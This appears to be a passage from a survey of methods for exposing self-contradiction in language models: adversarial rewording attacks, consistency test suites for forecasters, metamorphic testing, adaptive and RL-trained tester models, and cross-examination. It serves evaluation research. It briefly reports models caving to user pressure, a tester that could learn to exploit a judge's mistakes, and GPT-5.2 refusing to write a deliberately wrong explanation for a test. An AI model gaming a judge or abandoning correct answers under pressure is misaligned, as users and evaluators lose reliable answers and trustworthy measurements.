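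Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, gave GCG a fairer test. They asked models questions about a supplied document and searched for rewordings of the questions that made a faithful answer unfaithful. Their version of GCG replaced words within the question. A language model proposed words that fitted the context, a filter removed candidates too far from the original meaning, and the gradient ranked the rest. They compared it with other methods on three datasets and five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These are the average success rates over the 15 model-dataset combinations.

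| Method | What it uses from the target | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps (AutoDAN, simplified) | Output probabilities | 2% |
| Word swaps ranked by gradient (GCG) | Gradients | 11% |
| Whole-question rewrites (PAIR) | Replies only | 21% |
| Whole-question rewrites (SECA) | Output probabilities | 34% |

The two word-swapping methods used the same filters, so the gap between 2% and 11% suggests that gradients help choose among swaps. But SECA, which doesn't use gradients, beat GCG in all 15 combinations. Rewriting a whole question gives the search many more ways to vary the wording while keeping the meaning, and this seems to matter more than gradients.

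Not all of these successes are strict contradictions. The GCG and SECA searches looked for inputs that would make the target model reply "Unable to answer", and in 56% of SECA's successes the model declined, hedged or said it lacked information. A model that answers one wording and declines another is inconsistent, but it hasn't given two conflicting answers.

Gradients can also show where to edit while a language model decides how, much as attention did for LEGAL-BERT. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies this to reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The consistency rule is that if a reward model prefers one reply to another, it should still prefer it after both have been paraphrased. For each token tᵢ in a reply y to a prompt x, the search computes

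importance(tᵢ) = ‖∇R(x, y)‖,

where R is the reward and the gradient is taken with respect to the token's embedding. A large value means that a small change to the embedding would alter the reward a lot. GPT-4o then rewrites the text at the most important positions without changing its meaning. The program recomputes the gradients and repeats the process until the preference flips.

The rule holds only if people would still prefer the same reply after paraphrasing, and a change in tone can affect which one they prefer. In one published example, a gentle reply about drinking to cope with stress began "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down". The paraphrase began "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which some readers might reasonably like less.

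The same study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Inputs that had flipped a preference activated a recognisably different set of features from ordinary inputs. The researchers used this difference to detect and correct flips. A search could also favour edits that activate the features linked to flips, but it would face the same problem as with attention. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that such features can track words that accompany reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, can be perfectly accurate even if the model never uses that information.

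Other recent work uses a model's internal or output values without searching for new inputs. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) compares a model's token scores on a question and its paraphrase to find the steps where its reasoning is fragile, then uses those steps to improve the answer. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that compares hidden states across several replies to detect inconsistency. Researchers have also applied logical rules to newer models, but as fixed tests. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked models which of several candidate answers were correct and then which were incorrect, and often got conflicting replies.

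Sharma and colleagues could test closed models such as GPT-5-mini only with methods that rely on the models' replies, so only the developers can find out whether access to the models' internals would expose more contradictions.

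## How can a language model write a consistency test suite?

A tester who sees only a model's replies can have a second language model write the questions. A person chooses the consistency rule, the second model turns it into hundreds of question tuples, and a program scores the tested model's answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* automates every step after the choice of rule for ten rules of probability. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did most of the writing and checking.

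### Where the questions come from

The pipeline starts from base questions, each with a title, a resolution date and criteria for deciding the answer. The researchers collected these in three ways. In the first, they took more than 500 from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events, and kept the 242 that GPT-4o judged clear, precise and about real events.

They also had language models write questions from the news. Of 1,019 articles from July and August 2024, GPT-4o judged 744 suitable. The models drafted 832 questions from these, and 221 passed validation. News mostly reports things that happened, so the answer to such a question is usually yes. To balance this, GPT-4o wrote new versions of each question with one or two details changed. For example, it turned a question about Tesla upgrading the software of cars in China into one about Ford doing so in the United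 States. This produced 4,763 questions. A model with internet access then looked up what had happened, and the researchers kept the 2,621 questions with a settled answer.

They needed those answers only to compare consistency with accuracy. GPT-4o also wrote questions just for consistency tests, using little more than a topic, a few tags such as "Brazil" or "NBA", and six sample questions. The researchers used 900 of these questions, all of which resolve by 2028.

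### One pair of questions, stage by stage

In one published pair of questions, P is whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and Q is whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy before 2028. The pipeline can combine them into the tuple (P, Q, P and Q, P or Q).

The model must first decide whether P and Q are worth combining. Most random pairs make absurd questions, such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka grows more rice. For each rule that needs several base questions, GPT-4o scores 2,000 combinations from 0 to 10, giving reasons why someone might care about each one, and the pipeline keeps the 200 with the highest scores. P and Q both concern AI policy in neighbouring countries, so a high score would be reasonable.

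GPT-4o then writes the combined questions. For "P and Q" it wrote "Will both of the following occur before January 1, 2028", followed by the two events. The instructions for "P or Q" say not to ask "Will P happen or will Q happen?", because a reader may think it means which of the two will happen. The target never sees P and Q next to the combined question, so GPT-4o must copy every detail of their resolution criteria into it. Ordinary code sets the resolution date, for example to the later of the two original dates.

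Listing P and Q and stating the logical operation between them would have been safer, but the researchers decided against it because an unnatural format might make the target behave differently on combined questions.

In the next stage, another call to GPT-4o checks that the tuple has the right logical structure. The instructions for the implication rule include a plausible-looking pair that the checker should reject. Inferring that Asia has at least 3 billion residents in 2050 from the fact that at least half of the world's population lives there requires an assumption about the size of the world's population. Because the same model wrote the tuple, the checker may repeat its own misreadings.

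The pipeline then asks the target the four questions separately. Suppose the target answers 10% for P, 60% for Q, 5% for both and 80% for either. The probabilities of P and Q add up to 70%, and those of "both" and "either" add up to 85%, but the two sums should be equal. The last stage measures how badly the forecasts break this rule.

### The violation score as a guaranteed profit

As its violation score, the pipeline uses the profit that a Dutch book guarantees the bettor. If the forecaster accepted unlimited bets at fixed prices, the bettor could make unlimited money from even the smallest inconsistency, and the profit would measure nothing. The researchers therefore imagine a market maker that starts from the forecaster's probabilities and changes its prices as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of an event from q to p earns

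ln(p/q) if the event happens, and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not.

The bettor chooses new prices for all the questions in the tuple and adds up the gains and losses for each possible outcome. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

In the example, the bettor does best by moving the four prices to 12.7%, 66.4%, 3.8% and 75.3%, which satisfy the rule. If both countries act, all four events happen and the bettor earns 0.243 + 0.101 − 0.262 − 0.061 = 0.021. The profit is the same if only one country acts or if neither does, so the score is 0.021.

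For most rules, a computer has to find the best prices numerically, but negation has a simple formula. Let a be the forecast for an event and b the forecast that it will not happen. The forecaster has then given two probabilities for the same event, a and 1 − b. The bettor guarantees the most by moving both to a single value whose log-odds lie halfway between theirs, which gives

score = −2 · ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

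Take two pairs of forecasts whose sums both miss 1 by 0.1:

- **0.5 and 0.6.** The square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, and the score is about 0.010.
- **0.89 and 0.01.** The square roots are 0.939 and 0.033. They add up to 0.972, and the score is about 0.057.

Fluri and colleagues' negation score would be 0.1 for both pairs, but the arbitrage metric is more than five times as high for the second because its disagreement is more serious. In the first pair, the chance that the event will not happen is 50% by one answer and 60% by the other. In the second, it is 11% by one and 1% by the other, so an insurer relying on the forecasts could set premiums that differ by a factor of 11.

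The metric also tolerates noise. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score roughly 0.01, while a gap one tenth as large, between 0.5 and 0.51, scores only about 0.0001. The researchers count a tuple as a violation if it scores at least 0.01.

Scores from different rules can be added because they share a unit, but they aren't fully comparable, since a tuple of four questions gives the bettor more chances to profit than a tuple of two. When the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, GPT-4o's violations of one four-question rule fell from 35% to 23% of tuples, while its negation violations stayed at 49%. They also tried a score that tests whether random error in the forecasts could explain the gap. With that score, GPT-4o's violations of another rule rose from 65% to 89%.

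### The ten rules and how often models broke them

The researchers tested eight models from 2024, most of them on 500 tuples for each rule, or about 15,000 questions per model. The table gives the share of tuples that scored at least 0.01. It covers o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on questions from the forecasting websites, and GPT-4o on the questions for 2028.

| Rule | What the forecasts must satisfy | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
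|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Pr(P) + Pr(not P) = 1 | 58% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | Pr(P) = Pr(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 56% | 37% |
| Consequence | Pr(P) ≤ Pr(Q) if P implies Q | 27% | 7% |
| And-or | Pr(P) + Pr(Q) = Pr(P or Q) + Pr(P and Q) | 65% | 46% |
| And | Pr(P and Q) is at most the smaller of Pr(P) and Pr(Q), and at least Pr(P) + Pr(Q) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | Pr(P or Q) is at least the larger of Pr(P) and Pr(Q), and at most Pr(P) + Pr(Q) | 48% | 36% |
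| But | Pr(P or Q) = Pr(P) + Pr(Q and not P) | 60% | 58% |
| Conditional | Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) = Pr(P and Q) | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) × Pr(R given P and Q) = Pr(P and Q and R) | 30% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | Pr(P) = Pr(P given Q) × Pr(Q) + Pr(P given not Q) × Pr(not Q) | 47% | 35% |

The two models answered different questions, so the columns don't show which was more consistent. The rows are more informative. Both models did best on "consequence" and "and", which are inequalities. Inaccurate forecasts can still satisfy an inequality. For example, if P implies Q and the correct forecasts are 20% and 60%, a model that answers 5% and 90% still passes. Equations don't allow this leeway, and the models broke most of them far more often. A low violation rate may therefore be due as much to a rule that is easy to satisfy as to a consistent model.

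These rates are from 2024. In Potash's 2026 tests, the stronger models usually departed only slightly from the law of total probability (also called expected evidence).

### How this differs from adversarial search

The pipeline writes its tests automatically, but it doesn't adapt them to the target's answers. It produces all the tuples before testing begins, and the researchers call the tests static. If a target contradicts itself on the first ten questions about Canadian politics, the pipeline doesn't add more questions on that topic. It also discards the 1,800 least sensible of every 2,000 combinations, whether or not the target would have failed on them. To turn the pipeline into a search, a tester could set a minimum standard of relevance and rank the combinations that meet it by how badly the target is likely to do on them.

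The researchers also tried a version of the pipeline that starts from one question the tester cares about. GPT-4o writes related questions about its prerequisites, consequences and alternatives, and the pipeline builds tuples around the original question. This concentrates the tests on one forecast, but the pipeline still doesn't use the target's answers to choose the tests.

A static suite makes models' scores comparable. It can also ask about events in 2028, whose answers aren't yet known, so a model can't memorise them in training. But developers could train a model to pass the ten rules without making it a better forecaster. One experiment suggests how this could go wrong. The researchers wrote a program that asked GPT-4o-mini for the probability of an event and of its negation, then replaced the forecast with the bettor's corrected price. They then applied the program to its own output,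 up to a depth of four.

| Forecasts by GPT-4o-mini on news questions | Negation violations | "And" violations | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 20% | 0.185 |
| After four rounds of correction | 9% | 65% | 0.201 |

The corrections nearly removed the contradictions they were meant to fix, but "and" violations more than tripled and the forecasts became slightly less accurate. The researchers suggest using an adversarial agent that writes tests it expects the model to fail. Brown and colleagues built something close to this a year later.

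### Rules for tasks other than forecasting

Probability rules apply only to answers that are probabilities. For other language tasks, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers for consistency rules. They found 44 suitable papers and extracted 191 distinct rules for 24 tasks, from translation to detecting fake news. The most common kind of rule requires the answer to stay the same after a harmless change, such as a spelling mistake, an extra irrelevant sentence or a paraphrase. Other rules require the answer to change, for example when the tester adds a negation.

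Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of the rules for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. Ordinary code applies 15 of the rules, such as swapping characters. For the other 21, such as paraphrasing, the language model Hermes 2 rewrites the text using a prompt with a few examples.

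*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the resulting program and gives an example from GPT-4o. The model had to answer a question using only a given passage, or write "unknown" if it couldn't. The passage said that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asked which geological features glaciers form. The model correctly wrote "unknown". LLMORPH then added random spaces to the input, and the model answered "cirque", which broke the rule that the answer should stay the same.

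Comparing free-text answers is harder than comparing forecasts, where arithmetic is enough. LLMORPH uses a small language model to measure how similar two answers are in meaning, and by default treats a similarity of 0.8 or more as agreement. This can go wrong when two correct answers use different words, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I.

The researchers ran about 561,000 tests on three models from 2023 and 2024. The models' answers broke the rule in 18% of the tests, although people who checked a sample of these violations confirmed only 62% as real faults. The violation rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 70B and 21% for Hermes 2. It varied more between tasks than between models, with 12% for answering questions and 32% for naming relations.

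Violation rates ranged from 0% to 80%, depending mostly on the choice of rule. The highest rate came from swapping two things whose relation is not symmetrical. If a model says that A is B's parent, it should say that B is A's child when the tester swaps them, but the models usually failed to reverse their answer. The models almost never broke a rule for natural language inference under which, if A implies B and B implies C, the model must not say that A contradicts C. This rule is weaker than the transitivity rule that Minervini and Riedel used, which requires that A entail C. An average over 36 rules therefore depends heavily on which rules the tester includes.

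Cho and colleagues also reran every violation nine more times, for a total of about 99,000 reruns. Across all ten runs, 62% of the violations appeared more than half the time and 28% appeared every time. The rest appeared in only some runs, so a chance violation in a single run can look like a lasting inconsistency.

The researchers had correct answers to the original questions but used them only for comparison. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but its answers still satisfied the rule. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the answers broke the rule. The rules therefore exposed only about a quarter of the tests that started from a wrong answer. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the answers broke the rule. These would include any errors that appeared only after the change.

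### Asking a model to judge its own work

In the forecasting pipeline and LLMORPH, one model writes tests for others. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) has each target write its own test material. The target is instructed to produce something that meets a stated condition, then is asked in a separate prompt whether the result meets it. If the target answers no, it either failed to follow the original instruction or misjudged the result.

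The suite takes questions from five existing benchmarks on general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. For each question, the target uses at most three words to name the concept that the answer depends on. The suite then inserts the question or the concept into 12 test templates. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 3,951 tests covering 491 concepts on ten models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The table shows how often the models were inconsistent on ten of the templates.

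| What the model writes | What it should then conclude | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer with correct reasoning | Both are correct | 17% |
| A correct answer with faulty reasoning | Only the answer is correct | 21% |
| A wrong answer with faulty reasoning | Both are wrong | 10% |
| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | The reasoning is incomplete | 54% |
| An example of a concept | It is an example | 6% |
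| Something that is not an example | It is not an example | 17% |
| An example and attributes that it has | It has all of them | 11% |
| An example and attributes, at least one false | It lacks at least one | 4% |
| A list of examples | All of them are examples | 20% |
| A list of properties the concept reliably has | All of them hold | 11% |

The other two templates alter multiple-choice questions. In one, the model rewrites a question so that every original option is wrong, adds "None of the above", then answers the rewritten question. GPT-5.2 chose the new option in about 30% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in about 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 77%. Guessing among five options would give 20%. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 12 to 17 percentage points.

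The 54% in the table may partly reflect a flaw in the template. Its prompt includes an example answer to the question of which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime. The answer picks 11 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. This reasoning is complete, since every non-prime number from 2 to 24 is divisible by 2 or 3, but Mancoridis and Hitzig consider it incomplete because it doesn't rule out divisibility by 5. If a target imitates the example and then judges its own reasoning to be complete, that later judgment is correct.

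Some scores may also reflect how strictly the model judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later accepted only 39% of the attribute lists it had written to be entirely true, and correctly rejected 100% of those it had written to include a false attribute. A model that rejects most lists would produce this pattern even if it applied each concept the same way when writing and judging. Using both versions of the test exposes this problem, while either version alone would have been misleading.

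The rates also leave out many difficult cases. Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded a test if the target couldn't name a concept, got the original multiple-choice question wrong, or refused to write what the test required. GPT-5.2, for example, declined to give a deliberately wrong explanation of how often a 56-year-old should exercise. Because each target writes its own material, two models with the same score may have faced tests of different difficulty.

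The two studies also differ on how consistency relates to accuracy. Better forecasters tended to be more consistent, but the most consistent models in Mancoridis and Hitzig's suite also repeated more known medical mistakes.

### Do models invent new rules?

People wrote the rules in all three suites. GPT-4o selected which questions to combine, Hermes 2 reworded sentences, and the models tested by Mancoridis and Hitzig identified which concept a question depended on. None of these models proposed a new relation between inputs and answers. Users who want to add a rule to LLMORPH must specify, in code or in a prompt, how to change the input and how to compare the outputs.

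However, models can propose rules. Zheng and colleagues count 34 studies that use language models to help with metamorphic testing. In some of them, a model derives candidate rules from requirements, documentation or source code. Cho and colleagues report that the work they knew of in 2025 used such rules to test ordinary software, not language models.

A false rule does more harm than a badly worded question because it can spoil every test built on it, not just one. The ten probability rules are safe because they are theorems, but rules about language often hold for one task and fail for another. Zheng and colleagues give the example that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should not change its label, which is reasonable if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. But if the model scores how positive the review is, a stronger word may rightly raise the score, as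 Cho and colleagues point out about replacing "great" with "superb". A model that proposes rules would have to notice such exceptions, or a person would have to check each rule before using it.

A test suite could also do without explicit rules. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* keeps its combined questions in natural language, partly so that a later, more capable model could judge whether a set of forecasts makes sense as a whole. That model might notice contradictions that none of the ten rules covers, but its judgment could also be wrong.

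## How does a tester model learn where another model contradicts itself?

An adaptive tester, unlike a static test suite, uses the target's answers to decide what to ask next. It can learn from examples in its prompt, from training that rewards it for finding violations, or from the target's replies during a conversation.

### The adaptive loop

Brown and colleagues put the examples in the prompt. In their method, task elicitation, the tester guesses why the target failed and writes new questions to check the guess. For forecasting, they used only the conditional rule, which the target's forecasts F satisfy if

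F(P) · F(Q given P) = F(P and Q).

The search has five steps:

1. Put 100 question tuples from the fixed forecasting suite to the target, asking for five forecasts per question to reduce the effect of chance.
2. Show the tester the ten tuples with the highest violation scores.
3. Have the tester propose two weaknesses that could explain these scores and write five new tuples to test each one.
4. Score the target's forecasts on the new tuples and show the tester the results.
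5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until 30 tuples have scored above 0.30. The tester then writes 30 close variants, which makes a final set of about 60.

The prompt includes an example of a useful guess, that the target overestimates how much Elon Musk's tweets move Tesla's share price. To test this, the tester could ask how likely Musk is to tweet about a new Tesla product in 2025, how likely the shares are to rise by more than 5% within a week if he does, and how likely both are to happen. Brown and colleagues also warn the tester that it will be fined $1 million for guesses as vague as "The model is bad at conditional dependencies".

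An exaggerated belief breaks the rule only if it affects the target's answer to the second question more than its answer to the third, or vice versa. If the target overestimates the effect of a tweet equally in both, its forecasts are wrong but consistent.

### Scoring one tuple

Let a, b and c be the forecasts for P, for Q given P, and for both. The violation score is

v = |ab − c| / √(D + β), with D = ab[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] + c(1 − c),

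where β is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The numerator is the gap between the two sides of the rule. The denominator allows for random error: D is roughly the variance that ab − c would have if each forecast p had a random error with variance p(1 − p).

Suppose the target assigns a probability of 90% to the tweet, 30% to the rise if Musk tweets, and 10% to both. The rule requires 27% for both, so the gap is 0.17. D is 0.268, its square root is 0.518, and the score is 0.17/0.518 = 0.33, just above the threshold. The same gap produces a higher score when the probabilities are low, because the formula assumes less random error in that range. For example, forecasts of 10%, 30% and 20% also have a gap of 0.17, but they score 0.41.

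Choosing tuples by their scores also favors those that scored high by chance. A tuple whose true score is 0.25 may reach 0.31 because of noise, and the search will keep it. The 30 variants don't have to pass the threshold, so they give a fairer measure of how badly the target does on such questions.

### The effect of a stronger tester

Brown and colleagues ran the search with two testers, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The table shows the average violation scores.

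| Tester | Target: GPT-4o | Target: Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

A score of 0.62 is a serious contradiction. A target would get it by forecasting 90% for P, 60% for Q given P, and between 16% and 17% for P and Q together, when the rule requires 54%. For comparison, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports averages of 0.05 to 0.21 for the small model Qwen3-8B on the fixed suite. Those figures use the same type of score but test five other rules.

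The targets stayed the same, as in Jang and colleagues' comparison of two searches, so the near doubling came from changing the tester. GPT-4o scored as more consistent than Llama with both testers, which suggests that the ranking of targets may hold even when their scores change. DeepSeek-R1 is newer and larger than Llama and reasons at length before it replies, but with only two testers, we can't tell which of these advantages mattered.

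Higher scores don't always mean larger errors by the target, because a badly written tuple can also produce them. For example, one sample tuple in the tester's instructions asks how likely the Netherlands is to win three medals in men's track and field at the 2028 Olympics if the pole-vaulter Menno Vloon breaks the world record, but the criteria for the joint question refer to the 2028 World Championships. A target could give different answers to these questions without contradicting itself.

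### From failures to described weaknesses

Sixty failures are more useful to a developer who knows what they have in common. Brown and colleagues first filter the questions, keeping those that are difficult for the target model, which in forecasting means those with a high violation score. For diversity, they convert each question into an embedding and measure how close it is to the others. The last 30 forecasting tuples are deliberately similar to earlier ones, so the final set is less varied than its size suggests.

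A language model then proposes short descriptions of the questions and of the guesses behind them, and a clustering program merges descriptions that mean the same thing. The method builds a list from the remaining descriptions by repeatedly adding the one that most helps another language model predict the text of the whole set.

The resulting lists include specific claims, such as that Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked quantum computing too closely with artificial general intelligence (AGI), and genetic engineering too closely with new therapies. As a search against Llama 3.1 70B went on, the shares of questions about sports and about politics and economics fell, while the share about technology and AI stayed high.

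These patterns may partly reflect the tester's prompt, which after the first round called for very hard questions on technologies "such as AGI, quantum computing, genetic engineering". The violations on those topics can still be real, but they don't show that the target does worse on them than on other topics. The method for choosing descriptions can't show this either, because it favors descriptions that fit the failed questions without checking whether they fit the passed ones equally well. A tester could check by writing similar tuples on other topics and comparing the scores.

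### Trying the questions on other models

In Brown and colleagues' work, questions that testers wrote for strong targets, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally caused failures in weaker models too. A strong target gets the easy questions right, so the tester has to find harder ones.

OpenAI's o1-mini was an exception in the forecasting results. It did well on standard benchmarks, but the questions written for it were easier than those written for much weaker models. Brown and colleagues suggest that o1-mini was a poor forecaster. If so, the tester could have reached its threshold without writing hard questions. To produce questions that transfer, a tester should therefore search against a model that is strong at the task itself.

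Transfer from strong targets to weak ones is also less useful than the reverse, because searching against a cheap model and then testing the findings on an expensive one would save more money.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether the tester benefits from reading the target's written reasoning. GPT-4o, acting as the tester, saw either the target's reasoning and which answers were wrong, only which answers were wrong, or randomly chosen questions. Seeing the reasoning helped it write harder questions about legal contracts, but generally didn't help with multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions or questions about how polite a sentence is. The comparison didn't include forecasting, which resembles the contract questions in that the target has to work through several steps.

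The contract questions also show an advantage of consistency rules, which is that they don't need an answer key. A tester that writes its own key can get it wrong. In one published example, the tester marked as correct the option that a company's statements must be accurate "without regard to any exceptions", even though the contract it had written allows inaccuracies that do no serious harm to the company.

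### Training a tester to find contradictions

Unlike examples in a prompt, reinforcement learning changes the tester itself, adjusting its weights so that it produces more of whatever earned a reward. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a tester that rewords factual questions. The tester started as Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and the same model served as the target. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, acted as judge.

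A rewording earned 0 points if the judge classified it as changing the meaning or if the target still answered correctly. Otherwise, it earned 1 point for keeping the meaning, up to 1 for differing from other rewordings of the same question, and 1 or 2 depending on how wrong the target's answer was. An earlier training stage rewarded only keeping the meaning and varying the wording, because a tester that often changes the meaning would rarely earn the full reward and so would have little to learn from.

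This reward requires ground truth, since the judge compares the target's answer with the correct one. Each success is also a consistency violation because the target answered one wording correctly and another incorrectly. But the search misses contradictions in which both answers are wrong.

The table shows the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The last two columns cover only questions that the target answered correctly in their original wording.

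| Tester | Rewordings that kept the meaning | Failures with one rewording | Failures with at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65% | 34% | 74% |
| After the first stage | 80% | 39% | 76% |
| Fully trained | 87% | 55% | 87% |

Much of the gain came from writing more valid rewordings. If we divide the failures by the share of valid rewordings, the rate rises only from about 53% to 63%. For the other two targets in this comparison, it rises by four or five percentage points. These figures are approximate because the share of valid rewordings covers the whole dataset.

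The validity figures also depend on the judge that the tester learned to satisfy. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), one of the researchers checked 240 reworded robot instructions that a model judge had approved, and found that 32% changed the task. A tester rewarded for passing such a judge might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The trained tester also found failures in models it had never practised on. Across three datasets, GPT-5 failed on 6% to 10% of the questions it had first answered correctly when given one rewording, and on 15% to 26% when given five and counted as failing if it got any of them wrong. This is some evidence that what the tester learned on a weak model transfers to a much stronger one. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because some of the original answers will have been lucky guesses that GPT-5 wouldn't repeat even with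 the same wording.

A reward can also do without ground truth. *RISE* (2026) trains one model to write questions about images for another, which answers each question several times. If c is the share of replies that give the most common answer, part of the questioner's reward is

d = min(c, 1 − c).

The value of d is 0 if all eight replies agree, 0.125 if seven agree, and 0.5, its maximum, if four agree. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, also base a questioner's reward on how many answers match the majority. Both methods are meant to produce useful training questions, and they reward disagreement between answers to a single question. To train a tester for the conditional rule, a developer could use the violation score as the reward instead.

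Such a tester would also need to be trained to vary its questions. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained testers to find prompts that make a target write a particular text. Some testers learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the text. The researchers then trained new testers in rounds, penalising prompts that earlier versions were likely to write, and the new testers found other strategies. Testers trained with this general approach got their target to give chosen false answers 85% of the time. Without a similar penalty, a tester that looks for contradictions might find one confusing way to phrase a joint question and use it for every topic.

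### Cross-examination

Some contradictions appear only after several related answers. *LM vs LM* (2023) used one model to question another over several turns and expose factual errors. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) based its follow-up questions on the target's own explanation. In one example, one guest at a charity dinner was donating items for an auction and another was handing out flyers. Asked who was giving, the target wrote that the first guest was giving items but chose the second.

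The program breaks the question and the explanation into short statements and links those that share a term. It then writes a yes-or-no question and the answer that would fit the explanation. Here it asked whether donating items implies giving items, and the target should say yes.

Good follow-up questions were hard to write. To get full marks, an attempt needed a correct expected answer and a question that could reveal a contradiction. In the best version, 45% of attempts got full marks from at least two of three human raters. Another 30% produced no complete question, so about 64% of the finished questions got full marks. The best language model working without the program got full marks on 38% of attempts, or about 41% of its finished questions.

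*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) applied longer interrogations to personas, which are language models that play a particular person. Researchers use personas in place of human participants in surveys and training exercises. GPT-5 asks a persona ten standard questions about topics such as age, work and family, then 40 follow-ups based on its earlier answers. Other models look for contradictions and pick out facts to check on the web.

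One persona named its spouse, then said that this person had died in 2004, and later said the wedding was in 2018. A check that compares answers two at a time could miss this contradiction because it depends on all three answers.

Kim and colleagues interviewed 63 people and eight groups of ten personas. Their score for internal consistency combines the share of answers that don't contradict earlier ones with the share that address the question. The table shows results for the people and four of the persona groups.

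| Group | Answers without a contradiction | Answers that address the question | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 86% | 0.90 |
| Nemotron | 97% | 71% | 0.81 |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 98% | 38% | 0.53 |
| OpenCharacter | 54% | 11% | 0.16 |

None of the eight groups matched people on the combined score, but five contradicted themselves less often than people did. They lost points mainly for evasive or irrelevant answers. An evasive answer isn't a violation, but it can prevent the tester from finding one.

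The human result is also a measure of noise. The participants were describing their real lives, so the contradictions in 6% of their answers presumably came from slips, misunderstandings or mistakes by the judge. A persona with a similar rate may have no deeper inconsistency. The much higher rates for Character.ai and OpenCharacter are harder to explain this way.

In a smaller experiment with one persona from each group, the questioner stayed on one topic for the whole interview. The average combined score fell from 0.69 to between 0.59 and 0.64, depending on the topic. Some personas became evasive, while others kept answering and invented conflicting details.

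In a simple game, a rule can replace the judge in detecting contradictions. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the target picks a secret word from a fixed list and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A program tracks which words fit all the answers so far. If none do, the target has contradicted itself. The questioner in this game doesn't try to ask the most revealing questions, so an adaptive one might find contradictions sooner.

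### When a model gives in to pressure

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measured how long models keep a correct answer when a user challenges it. The study tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 700 questions in 39 academic subjects. A model that first answered correctly faced up to eight follow-ups. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) describes these follow-ups, which include asking the model to reconsider, suggesting a wrong answer, being rude, citing an expert or the majority, and pretending to agree while slipping in a mistake.

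Li and colleagues treated the first wrong answer as the end of the conversation's "survival". If h(u) is the share of remaining conversations that fail in round u, the share that survive t rounds is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

In the test set, 88 of 140 conversations (63%) failed within eight rounds. A constant failure rate of about 12% per round would give the same total, but the average failure would then come in round 4. The actual average was round 5.7, so the risk rose as the conversations went on. The 63% failure rate may not apply to the full data, since the study's 36,951 turns imply more than 4,000 conversations.

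An answer that changes after a challenge is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction between separate chats. In separate chats, the target has the same information each time, so two conflicting answers can't both be right. A challenge adds information, which can justify a different answer. Suppose a model is 80% confident that the answer is A rather than B, and a user says that an expert chose B. If experts choose B five times as often when B is right as when A is right, the odds change from 4:1 in favour of A to 5:4 in favour of B, so the model should change its answer.

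Li and colleagues could count each change as an error because they knew the correct answers. Without an answer key, a tester can't tell whether the model has given in or corrected itself. The problem is greater when the challenge includes an argument. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a second model writes reasons for a wrong answer, prompted to make them as believable as possible. A target that accepts them has made a mistake, but it hasn't given two answers on the same evidence. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) treats the decision to change an answer as a skill, and trains a model to judge an argument against its first answer before it answers again.

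A bare "Are you sure?" adds almost no information, so if the model then changes its answer, that is better evidence of instability. Even then, the model may have found a real mistake on its second attempt.

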